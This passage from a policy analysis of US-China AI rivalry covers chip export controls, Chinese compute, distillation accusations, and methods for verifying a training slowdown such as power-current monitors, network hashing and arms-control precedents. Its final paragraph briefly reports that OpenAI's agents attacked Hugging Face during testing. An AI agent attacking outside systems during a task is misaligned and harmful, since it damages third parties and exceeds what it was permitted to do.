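The most serious objection concerns war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes it as hard to imagine that either country would attack a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless, but suggests an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. The threat of attack would then be most believable at the last moment, when leaders had the least time to think. A government might also wrongly convince itself that a limited strike would stay limited.

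Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang answer that governments will be tempted to sabotage each other's projects whether or not anyone recommends it, so they should make the situation more stable, for example by saying in advance what would provoke an attack and by building data centres away from cities. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, however, argues that deterrence breaks down when the winner's advantage could last almost forever, because each side then has reason to launch an unsafe system before the other can. This argument is most convincing if a country could finish the system before anyone noticed.

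To deter a secret project, a government must be able to detect it and tell it apart from ordinary AI development. A government that can do both reliably can also check whether its rival is keeping a promise to slow down, and has less need to threaten its rival's power stations.

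## Whether chip controls help or block an agreement

The United States already slows Chinese AI by limiting which chips Chinese companies can buy or rent. People who want an agreement with Beijing disagree about whether these controls help. Some think the controls allow more time for safety work, some would give them up in exchange for a slowdown, and others think they convince Beijing that safety talks are a way to hold China back.

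### What Chinese companies may buy and rent

Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced American AI chip on sale to China. A January rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), sets the limit. A chip's total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, must be below 21,000. Its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can fetch data, must be below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes per second. The B200, from Nvidia's next generation (Blackwell), exceeds both limits, at about 36,000 and 8,000.

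Trump had promised in 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, so the limits seem to follow a political decision more than any estimate of what a dangerous model would need. Officials review applications for chips below both limits case by case and refuse the rest by default. The exporter must certify that the sale won't delay American orders, and that China and Macau will get at most half as many of the chips as American customers. An independent American laboratory must check each shipment. The conditions cover supply, security and who uses the chips, but not how safely the buyer develops its models.

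Under the January rule, a Chinese company had little chance of a licence to put advanced chips in its own data centre in Malaysia, but it could rent the same chips from a Malaysian company. In November the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed most of that gap. Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere if they know it will give companies with Chinese headquarters "a significant volume of computing power". They also need one to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company.

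The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million TPP at one data centre or several linked ones, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s. By the figures in the MIRI draft treaty, that many chips running at full capacity could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training in about seven weeks, but would take more than four years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule therefore blocks unlicensed frontier training at a single site but still allows smaller models to be trained. It also exempts systems that recommend products and videos. These run on the same chips, so officials will have to find out what a data centre is using them for.

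### Who is refusing the H200s

Washington has approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but few chips have arrived. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes a stockpile of about 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong to Beijing not having approved large imports. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Chinese companies want the chips. By late October, according to the same report, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Bessent instead blamed "a paucity of orders from the Chinese", AsiaOne reported.

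The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, then stopped shipping them without explaining why (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)). At roughly $30,000 a chip, that is about 80,000 chips. In mid-July an American official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026)). Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the stockpile as sales, or Reuters' sources overstated it. Even so, the main obstacle to H200 imports this autumn came from the Chinese government.

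### How much compute China has

Huawei makes most of China's domestic AI chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI expect it to produce 1.5 million in 2026, against about 6 million from Nvidia. Huawei's newest chip has about a seventh of the speed of Nvidia's B300, so Huawei's total compute output is roughly 25 times smaller than Nvidia's. They expect Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030. SMIC, which fabricates Huawei's chips, can't pack transistors as densely as TSMC, and American controls deny China the machines that would let it do so.

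Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated the computing capacity of one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They counted cooling units in satellite photographs to work out how much power the buildings could use, then assumed each building was filled with the chips Huawei had sold four months before it opened. Their estimate was the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, about 7 percent of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The method is rough, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2.

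| Compute | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Huawei's Horinger site | 81,000 |
| H200s reported in Hong Kong | 600,000 |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | about 750,000 |
| Compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, 2026 | 1 million |
| SpaceX's Colossus 2 site | about 1.1 million |
| Nvidia's output in 2026 | about 19 million |

(The two output figures follow from Somala and Bye's estimate that Huawei's newest chip does half the work of an H100.)

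The figure for rented compute comes from the South China Morning Post, as reported in the Russian site ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* ("China gets round US sanctions through the cloud", 2026), which forecast that it would reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If the figure is right, Chinese companies rent more compute abroad than Huawei makes in a year, and the November rule matters more than the argument over H200s.

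China doesn't lack buildings or electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds in China and 56 in the United States, a much smaller gap than the one in chips.

### Do the controls buy time?

Chip controls have clearly cut China's supply of compute. They have done much less to delay Chinese models, which trail American ones by three to seven months on most estimates, while Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's by four years. Rented chips, smuggled chips, efficient methods and copying from American models all help explain why the gap in models is so much smaller. The November rule is a fair test of how much rented chips matter. If it works and the American lead still hasn't grown by late 2027, they mattered less than supporters of the controls believe.

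The controls may slow China more in the future than the past American lead suggests. Companies need chips to run models as well as train them, and AI agents now do a growing share of AI research. A laboratory with ten times the chips can run ten times as many of these agents. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January that serving customers used the vast majority of his company's compute, and that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times more compute (eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race*, 2026). If AI research speeds up in proportion to the number of agents, a shortage that set China back a few months in 2025 could set it back much further in 2027.

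Extra time makes people safer only if American companies use it for safety work, which the controls don't require. The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the November rule by citing the risk that China will use AI for weapons, spying and disinformation. Those risks are real, but they are reasons to stay ahead. An administration that rejects a slowdown will presumably want companies to use a longer lead to get further ahead. The controls could also make Chinese models less safe if, as Graylin heard in Shanghai, developers who lack chips cut corners on safety. The controls therefore provide time for safety mainly as part of a plan like Amodei's, and the United States has adopted only the half of his plan that restricts China.

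### Could Washington trade them for a slowdown?

Access to chips is probably the strongest incentive the United States could offer China. Chinese companies keep asking for them, and no other country can supply them on the same scale. The two governments have traded concessions on export controls before. In November 2025 Washington suspended a rule that extended its blacklists to subsidiaries of listed companies, and Beijing suspended broad new controls on rare earths, each for a year. The H200 licences followed trade negotiations, so Washington has already used some of this leverage, and China made no public promise about AI safety in return.

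The technology the US still restricts is worth more than the H200. Dealers in China were asking over 20 million yuan for a Blackwell server, more than three times the H200 price. Beijing might also want chipmaking equipment or access to TSMC's factories.

If the US sold China hardware in return for a promise to pause AI training, China could break the promise and keep the hardware. For example, if the US sold it a million B300s for a two-year pause and China resumed training after six months, China would still have the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s. That is more than three times Huawei's output for 2026, and China would be better placed to race than before the deal. Selling chipmaking machines would be worse, because they would keep producing chips.

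Rented compute avoids much of this problem. A licence can expire, and an operator in Singapore can cut off a customer whose government has broken an agreement. Washington now restricts remote access, so it could offer that access as a concession and later withdraw it. But Beijing has held back the H200 because it doesn't want to depend on American technology, and renting chips that Washington could switch off would make China more dependent still. Beijing might accept rented compute as a supplement for a few years, but probably not as the main reward for slowing down.

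Politics in Washington is the other obstacle. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12 amid allegations of an affair with a Chinese spy, though Beijing denies that the woman was one. According to *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026), the remote-access rule was the first policy response to the scandal. A president who offered China better chips this winter would face a hostile Congress, even if he got a good deal. In a bargain like Salib's, Washington would therefore be free to apply pressure but hardly able to ease it.

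### Do they convince Beijing that safety means containment?

Chinese officials and state media said so after Amodei's essay. Chip controls also make it harder for Chinese safety advocates to argue that Washington would treat China fairly under an agreement.

The controls are only partly responsible for speeding up China's search for chip independence. China was trying to make more of its own chips well before 2022. The controls gave Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, and by August domestic chips had taken much of the Chinese market, as James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. But when Washington loosened the rules in January, Beijing reportedly urged companies to hold off buying and use Chinese chips. It has since rationed H200s, and wants companies to save them for training and run their finished models on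 Chinese processors. This suggests that easing the controls does not make Beijing relax about independence.

Lifting the controls tomorrow would probably not end China's drive for chip independence, but it would give China a lot of compute in the meantime. It matters more for an agreement that American leverage will shrink as Huawei improves. Somala and Bye's forecast suggests this will be slow, so Washington doesn't need to trade the controls away this year for fear that they will lose their value. But it can't count on them as leverage for a treaty in the late 2030s.

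### Distillation and China's own export controls

The technology dispute now covers AI models as well as chips. In September three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of copying American models on an industrial scale, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes companies sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers and sending millions of requests through proxies that hid the requests' origin. The agencies acknowledge that distillation is a legitimate technique, but they say these companies broke the American developers' terms of use and made copying the core of their strategy.

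The agencies concluded that copying considerably shortened development and cut its cost. The amount of copied text alone doesn't show how much of China's progress came from copying, because a small amount of well-chosen text can make a large difference late in training, when a model learns to reason through problems. The advisory mentions "billions of tokens" (a token is a word or part of one). Ten billion would be less than a tenth of a percent of the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to train V3.

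An American slowdown would also slow any Chinese company that relies on copying. A crackdown on copying would weaken that effect by pushing Chinese companies to make more of their progress independently. It could still be worthwhile if it delayed them long enough.

On October 16 China proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its own export control list. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, of agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure, and of some advanced chip designs, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models on computers abroad, but foreigners could still use them over the internet, and technology already public would be exempt (AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI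 exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). The commerce ministry called the revision routine and not directed at any country (Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*, 2026).

The ministry also cited the risk of "misuse and abuse" (Chan, 2026, *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*). A government that licenses model exports could use the same office to stop a company from releasing a model that helps people make pathogens. But most of what the draft would ban seems to be secrets or commercial advantages, and existing open-weight models are exempt as public technology. For now, the main diplomatic effect is that Beijing also has AI restrictions it could offer to relax.

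### Keeping chips out of the talks

A shared slowdown would have to address chip controls, because it would restrict how chips are used for training and inspectors would count chips to check compliance. Beijing would ask why it should accept a common limit while Washington kept chip controls that set a lower one for China alone.

Whether chip controls help or block an agreement depends on how high the agreement sets the ceiling on training. If China could reach the ceiling with Huawei's chips, it couldn't use American chips to train anything larger without breaking the agreement. The United States could then relax its controls at less risk, though China would be able to run more copies of the models it had. If the ceiling were higher, China would need imported chips to reach it. The United States would then have to supply them or admit that it could train larger models than China under the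 same formal limit.

Parallel safety tracks don't require the US and China to settle their dispute over chips, because the two governments can compare tests for dangerous AI abilities while the dispute continues. Sheehan wants to keep chips out of the talks partly for this reason and partly because he distrusts a bargain over them.

By that standard the 2026 summits did fairly well. None of the published texts trades safety for chips, and American officials said before Shenzhen that Trump would not raise Nvidia with Xi. Stan reported that Ker Gibbs, a former head of the American Chamber of Commerce in Shanghai, predicted the scandal would "be in the room even if semiconductors aren't discussed". Bessent said afterwards that the spying allegations had not come up.

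Chip controls and safety talks are less separate inside the American government. The Treasury, which leads the SI Dialogue, also wrote the November chip rule with the National Security Council, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Chinese negotiators who want to discuss chips will therefore be talking to the department that helped write the rule. The rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts said the new curbs would test the détente between the two countries.

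Keeping chips out of the talks has also been easy so far, because neither government has asked the other for a major concession. A request to limit training would bring them back in. A smaller, earlier test will be how the Bureau handles licences for data centres that already supply Chinese companies with large amounts of compute. These data centres have until about February 17, 2027, to get a licence, and the Bureau will decide each case separately. If it refuses nearly all of them, that would suggest Washington wants to deny China remote access. If it approves many for short terms, Washington could later offer to extend that access, or threaten to cut it off, in negotiations over a slowdown.

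## Whether a slowdown could be verified

A limit on training would be another reason to include chips in the talks, because each government would have to check what the other country's chips were doing. Researchers outside government can usually spot a very large data centre, and they have traced more than three-quarters of the world's AI chips to an owner. But no system in use would let either government confirm what the other country's data centres are computing without exposing companies' secrets.

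### What outsiders can already see

Chips are the easiest ingredient of AI to count because the most advanced ones come from very few factories, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset. The industry depends on TSMC, three makers of high-bandwidth memory, and ASML, the Dutch company that supplies its most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that inspectors could therefore follow every new AI chip from the factory to its data centre. That would require a shared register, which doesn't exist, and access to the Chinese factories that make Huawei's chips.

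Chips that companies have already bought are harder to account for. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owns them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributes about 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't establish where it is, and Epoch has traced only 15 percent of the chips to specific buildings, though it was looking only for the largest sites.

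Large data centres can be recognised in satellite photographs by the equipment that cools them. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts (MW) day and night, which takes enough cooling equipment to be visible. Cottier and Bye identified such equipment at Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia. In one test, image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The sample was small, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity records can also help, but only where the power company cooperates. Even then, a data centre may be hard to tell from a paper mill, which can draw just as much power just as steadily.

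### Confirming what the chips compute

A photograph can't show whether a data centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions, so most proposals begin with the operator declaring which chips it has and what they did. Inspectors then check that the declaration is true and complete.

| What inspectors check | How | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips exist and who has them | Factory and sales records, a shared register | Outside estimates exist; the register is a proposal |
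| Where the large sites are | Satellite photographs, electricity records | In use, reliable above about 10 MW |
| Which chips are in a declared site | Visits, seals and cameras | Ready to use, but needs many inspectors |
| Whether the chips are training a model | Sensors on the power supply | Laboratory prototypes |
| What data enters and leaves | Recorders on the network cables | Design |
| Whether the declared computation took place | Repeating random samples of it | Proposal, with some early research |
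| Whether the model obeys the rules | Tests that keep the model secret | Small pilot; security doubtful |

Visits are the most familiar verification method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as deployable now but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. An inspector can count the chips at a site but learns little about what they compute after the visit.

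Sensors could fill that gap. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded more than 23 hours of electrical current. He trained a program to recognize permitted work, which here meant running a finished model or sitting idle, and to flag anything else. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second stretches that contained training, including deliberately disguised training. When used as a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds. Earlier programs had been trained on examples of forbidden work, and some did much worse on disguises that weren't among those examples.

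This is an impressive result for one chip running a very small model. The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but at that rate a site with 1,000 chips would produce more than 100 false alarms an hour, and inspectors would soon stop investigating them. The monitor also depends on good recordings of the permitted work. If the recordings are faulty, it can miss training without any sign of a problem, so inspectors would have to supervise the recordings and regularly test the monitor on known training runs.

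Another approach is to record everything that passes through a data centre's cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that gives inspectors only a hash of each piece of data, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the original. The operator keeps the data and has to produce the matching original inside a secure facility if the inspectors ask about a particular hash.

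Inspectors would have to check only a small part of an operator's records. If the operator misreports a share *f* of them and inspectors examine *k* at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks give a 96 percent chance of finding one, however much data the site handles. Neither country would trust a chip the other had made, so the device doesn't rely on any processor that both have to trust. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

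The last step is to confirm that the declared computation is the one the chips performed. Suppose a company declares that 2,000 chips spent March training a model to read X-rays. Inspectors could pick an hour at random, repeat that part of the training on computers both sides trust, and check whether they get nearly the same result. They would also add up all the declared work and compare it with what 2,000 chips can do in a month. If the declared work needs only half of that capacity, the company would have to account for the rest. Nobody has yet combined these steps at a working data centre with a rival government observing.

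### How long it would take

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside the AI chips, taps on the network, and sensors that measure power and similar signals. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Each complete layer could in principle verify an agreement alone, so a country that cheated would have to get past all six. If each layer independently had an even chance of catching a violation, all six would miss it one time in 64. In practice the layers would not be fully independent, because a small, loyal team would be harder to learn about through any of the three human layers.

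Some layers are much closer to ready than others. Whistleblower schemes and interviews need little preparation. The security features in today's chips are probably too easy to break, and replacing four million H100s with better-protected chips would cost about $120 billion. Taps and sensors are more promising because technicians could add them to existing machines. However, Baker and colleagues expect that it will remain possible to circumvent all three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

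Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) give the clearest timetable in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They judge that compliance with rules on what data centres compute cannot be verified today but could be "within a few years if serious efforts are made". Verification devices outside the chips might take only several months to design, build and install. Features inside the chips would take several years, since manufacturers would have to design new chips and customers would have to replace the old ones.

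The estimate of a few years is less optimistic than it sounds, because the period begins only when governments start spending serious money, and there is little sign that they have. Harack and colleagues did deliberately assume difficult conditions, including fast progress in algorithms and secret military uses of AI. Seventeen months after the estimate, the field had some good prototypes but no installed system. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes those working on the technology as a small group of engineers. One of the companies involved, Amodo, hosted the chip in Kimpson's experiment. It argues in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that both countries could pace AI "without having to naively trust one another", though it would profit if governments agreed.

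Amodei fears a swarm of AI agents that could arrive by September 2027, almost certainly before the more refined verification methods are ready. An agreement reached in 2027 would have to rely on visits, interviews, intelligence and simpler rules. The simplest rule is a shutdown, because a data centre that draws no power isn't training anything. The MIRI draft treaty uses this as a fallback. Where inspectors can't tell what chips are doing, the operator switches them off and the inspectors check that they stay off. A complete halt is therefore easier to verify than a moderate slowdown that lets companies keep serving customers, but far fewer people would accept a halt.

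### How small a site must inspectors watch?

The answer depends on the compute threshold. In practice an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, roughly 40 percent of its top speed. A thousand of them perform 4 × 10¹⁷. To reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level above which Scher and colleagues would ban training, they need

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁷) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

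A thousand H100s draw about 1 MW, a tenth of what a site must draw for satellites to detect it reliably. Their cooling equipment looks much like a hospital's or a supermarket's. Enforcing the MIRI limit therefore requires knowing about sites far too small to find from space.

Other proposals set higher limits. Koopmanschap and Barten list one at 10²⁵ FLOP and two at 10²⁷, and the difference is enormous:

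| Site | Power | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | 289 days | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | 29 days | 289 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 289 days |

With a limit of 10²⁷, only sites with tens of thousands of chips matter, and those are hard to hide. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 MW at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, few enough for inspectors to cover. It put the number above 0.1 MW at 10,000 to 30,000. The number above 1 MW must lie between these two estimates, not counting any that are hidden.

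The methods Baker and colleagues describe also assume large sites and cover the use of thousands of chips for several months. Five thousand H100s running for three months would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, 16 times the MIRI limit. Advocates of a low threshold therefore can't rely on that work alone to show that their treaty is verifiable. They have to depend much more on tracking chips from the factory, because inspectors don't have to find a chip they have followed since it was made.

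Tracking can't do this for chips people already own. A thousand H100s are about 0.02% of the chips that Epoch couldn't trace to a company. If every country declared its stock honestly when it joined, the uncertainty would be greatest in the early years of an agreement and shrink each year as old chips wore out and inspectors followed the new ones.

### What a compute threshold can't measure

A fixed threshold gets weaker as algorithms improve. If the compute needed to reach a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, then in six years a thousand H100s could train in about 40 days a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today. Governments could keep lowering the threshold, but each reduction would add smaller sites to monitor. Verification by counting chips would therefore work well for some years and then get steadily worse, unless the agreement also slowed research on algorithms,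 as the MIRI draft would.

Research is much harder to monitor than hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers worked out about half the innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. No known method could find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them. The number of people able to advance the frontier is also small, perhaps tens of thousands.

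Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance, including resident auditors, searches under an international warrant, and AI programs that scan a company's code for forbidden research. He guesses that a ban would cut work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, mostly because companies and investors would obey the law, though he calls this figure speculative. If efficiency gains fell in the same proportion, a threefold improvement would take at least ten years instead of one, which would matter more than any sensor.

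The guess also depends on people doing the research. Fear of prison deters a scientist but not a model, and a capable model can be copied thousands of times. A government could monitor AI systems doing research much more closely than human researchers without violating anyone's privacy, provided it knew where the systems were running. An agreement made before AI can do most of this research would be much easier to check than one made afterwards.

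Developers can also improve models after the main training run by training them further on particular skills, giving them tools, or letting them spend longer on a problem. The draft treaty limits further training of older models to 10²³ FLOP, which takes a thousand H100s about three days, but giving a model better tools may use almost no compute. Some further training also resembles ordinary use, since the model spends much of its time producing answers. Inspectors could instead test the models for dangerous abilities. Some recent chips, including the H100, can run such a test so that each side learns only the result, and Britain's AISI has tried this with Anthropic. It is unclear whether the protection would withstand a determined government.

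Verifying a slowdown at military sites is more a political problem than a technical one. Exempting these sites would leave out the uses each country fears most, but including them would require each military to open its most secret computers to a rival. Harack and colleagues suggest that governments keep AI data centres away from other sensitive equipment, so that inspectors can visit one without seeing the other. They think that even after five years of work, rules on AI-enabled weapons would be only partly verifiable. A ban on training new frontier models at military sites might be achievable, but a rule about what a drone's software may decide probably isn't. That is another reason to doubt that anyone could check the military promise Bessent announced after Shenzhen.

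### Missiles, warheads and germs

Rival powers have accepted intrusive inspections before. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had eliminated 2,692 missiles while inspectors watched. American inspectors also spent 13 years stationed outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in the Urals, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors watched a plant in Utah.

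The Votkinsk factory posed a problem similar to the one inspectors would face in a data centre. The factory still made a long-range missile that the treaty allowed, part of which closely resembled a missile that it banned. Inspectors could tell the two apart, without learning how to build either, by measuring what came out of the gate and X-raying some of the containers.

New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011, allowed each side 18 inspections a year at the other's bases. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which stayed under covers that hid their design. Cankaya and colleagues want to use hashes in a similar way, to allow checks without revealing secrets. The treaty also shows that even military sites can be inspected if what the inspectors check is narrow enough.

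AI limits are harder to verify than missile limits in one important way, because the same chip can train a forbidden model in the morning and serve customers in the afternoon. Counting chips therefore only shows Washington where to look next, whereas counting warheads told it most of what it wanted to know. A deleted training run also leaves no physical residue, while inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can wipe a wall with a cloth and find particles of uranium enriched there years before. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) goes through the agency's methods one at a time to see which have an equivalent for AI.

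Inspections also depend on continued political support. The pandemic interrupted New START inspections in March 2020. Russia refused to resume them in 2022, during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, with no right of refusal, but Scher notes that no country has ever demanded one.

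The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, shows what can happen when a treaty bans an entire class of weapon without providing for inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union had helped draft the treaty but was already expanding a secret weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that appeared to make vaccines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. For more than a decade, Moscow blamed contaminated meat.

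This history weakens the case for signing an AI agreement first and working out how to verify it later. It also weakens the case for relying on whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues point out that developing a leading model takes hundreds of people, any of whom might talk. Google credited 1,254 contributors for its first Gemini model. But the Soviet programme had many times that number, and no senior scientist from it defected until 1989.

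### How much certainty is enough

No arms treaty has offered perfect certainty of compliance. In 1988, Paul Nitze, Ronald Reagan's arms control adviser, told the Senate that verification was good enough if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit.

The payoffs of the earlier prisoner's dilemma give a rough idea of what this requires. A country earned 3 points if both slowed down, 4 if it raced alone and 1 if both raced. Suppose that a country caught racing in secret loses its advantage, because the other starts racing too. If *d* is the chance of being caught in time, cheating earns on average

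4 × (1 − *d*) + 1 × *d* = 4 − 3*d*.

That is less than 3 when *d* exceeds one-third, so even mediocre inspections would make cheating a bad bet. But if racing alone were worth 10 points because it brought lasting dominance, *d* would have to exceed seven-ninths, or about 78 percent.

How soon a secret project is found matters as much as the odds of finding it. A Chinese project six months behind would have to catch up before it could pull ahead, so Washington would have some time to find it. Beijing would not have that time, because a secret American project would start in the lead. Harack and colleagues ask how worried a government should be if a perfect verification system covered 80 percent of a rival's hardware. If the United States has five times as much compute as China, the 20 percent of American compute left uncovered would equal China's total. China therefore has more reason to demand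 strict inspections, although American politicians are more likely to ask for them.

Each government needs to rule out a secret project big enough to overtake it, but it doesn't need to catch every small violation. A hidden site with a thousand chips could break the MIRI limit in a month, but the resulting model would be smaller than many that people already use. If the threshold is high, today's methods come reasonably close to ruling out hidden sites large enough to matter, but not secret work inside declared sites. As algorithms improve, smaller projects will become dangerous and the same methods will offer less assurance.

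### What spies can and can't supply

Arms control has long relied partly on intelligence. Agreements from SALT I in 1972 to New START allowed each side to monitor the other with satellites and other "national technical means", and forbade interference with them. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. An AI agreement would probably divide the work similarly, with inspectors checking declared data centres and intelligence agencies looking for undeclared ones.

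Intelligence services are well suited to searching for a secret AI project. A project large enough to overtake a superpower would need tens of thousands of chips, a steady supply of electricity and some of the few people who know how to train frontier models. Agencies can track purchases, intercept messages and notice when well-known researchers stop publishing. They can do this without the other government's permission, and neither country would stop because of a treaty.

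They are much less likely to know what a known data centre is computing from one week to the next. Harack and colleagues doubt that hacking and spying can provide reliable, continuous access to this information. Human sources are also easy to lose. Between 2010 and 2012, China reportedly killed or jailed more than a dozen people spying for the CIA. Beijing may find it easier to monitor American work, because American companies publish more and their employees talk to journalists.

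Intelligence agencies can also see violations where there are none. In 2003 the American and British governments went to war over Iraqi weapons of mass destruction that did not exist. If an agency mistook an ordinary data centre for a secret training site, its government might abandon a slowdown that the other side was keeping. Even when an agency is right, it may be unable to show its evidence without exposing a source, which makes it hard to convince allies or the accused country. Inspectors can visit the suspected site and clear an innocent country. Intelligence alone could probably support an informal pause of a few months, in which each side watched for large new projects, but a slowdown lasting years would need inspectors as well.

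Some Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work on the problem together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 24, 2026) discusses methods based on oversight, technical proof and infrastructure, and how the two countries could develop tools that both would trust. Nuclear testing offers a useful precedent for doing this before agreeing on any limits. In 1988, when Washington and Moscow disagreed about how to measure underground nuclear explosions, American scientists took their instruments to a Soviet test site in Kazakhstan and Soviet scientists took theirs to Nevada. Two years later, the governments settled the inspection rules for a test-limit treaty that had been unratified since 1974. The equivalent for AI might be a trial of power sensors and network recorders in one American and one Chinese data centre, using models that are already public.

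## Whether separate national action makes AI safe enough

Until inspectors can verify a slowdown, both countries depend on the precautions that each government and its companies take on their own. Sheehan (2026) expects self-interest to drive those precautions. China has registered chatbots since 2023, and the US government has published tests of Chinese models since 2025, so there is now some evidence of where self-interest works.

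### What Chinese companies must do

Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public a generative AI service able to influence public opinion have had to assess its safety and register it under a system run by the Cyberspace Administration. In practice, the rule covers almost every chatbot. The developer writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of a set of permitted ones, so a company can't pass with a chatbot that refuses everything.

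Registration is binding, but the 31 risks mostly concern content, such as subversion, pornography, discrimination and breaches of privacy. None specifically covers help with biological weapons or loss of control. The rules also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public. A Chinese company whose agents attacked another company during testing, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, would therefore not have broken the registration rules, though it might have broken other laws.

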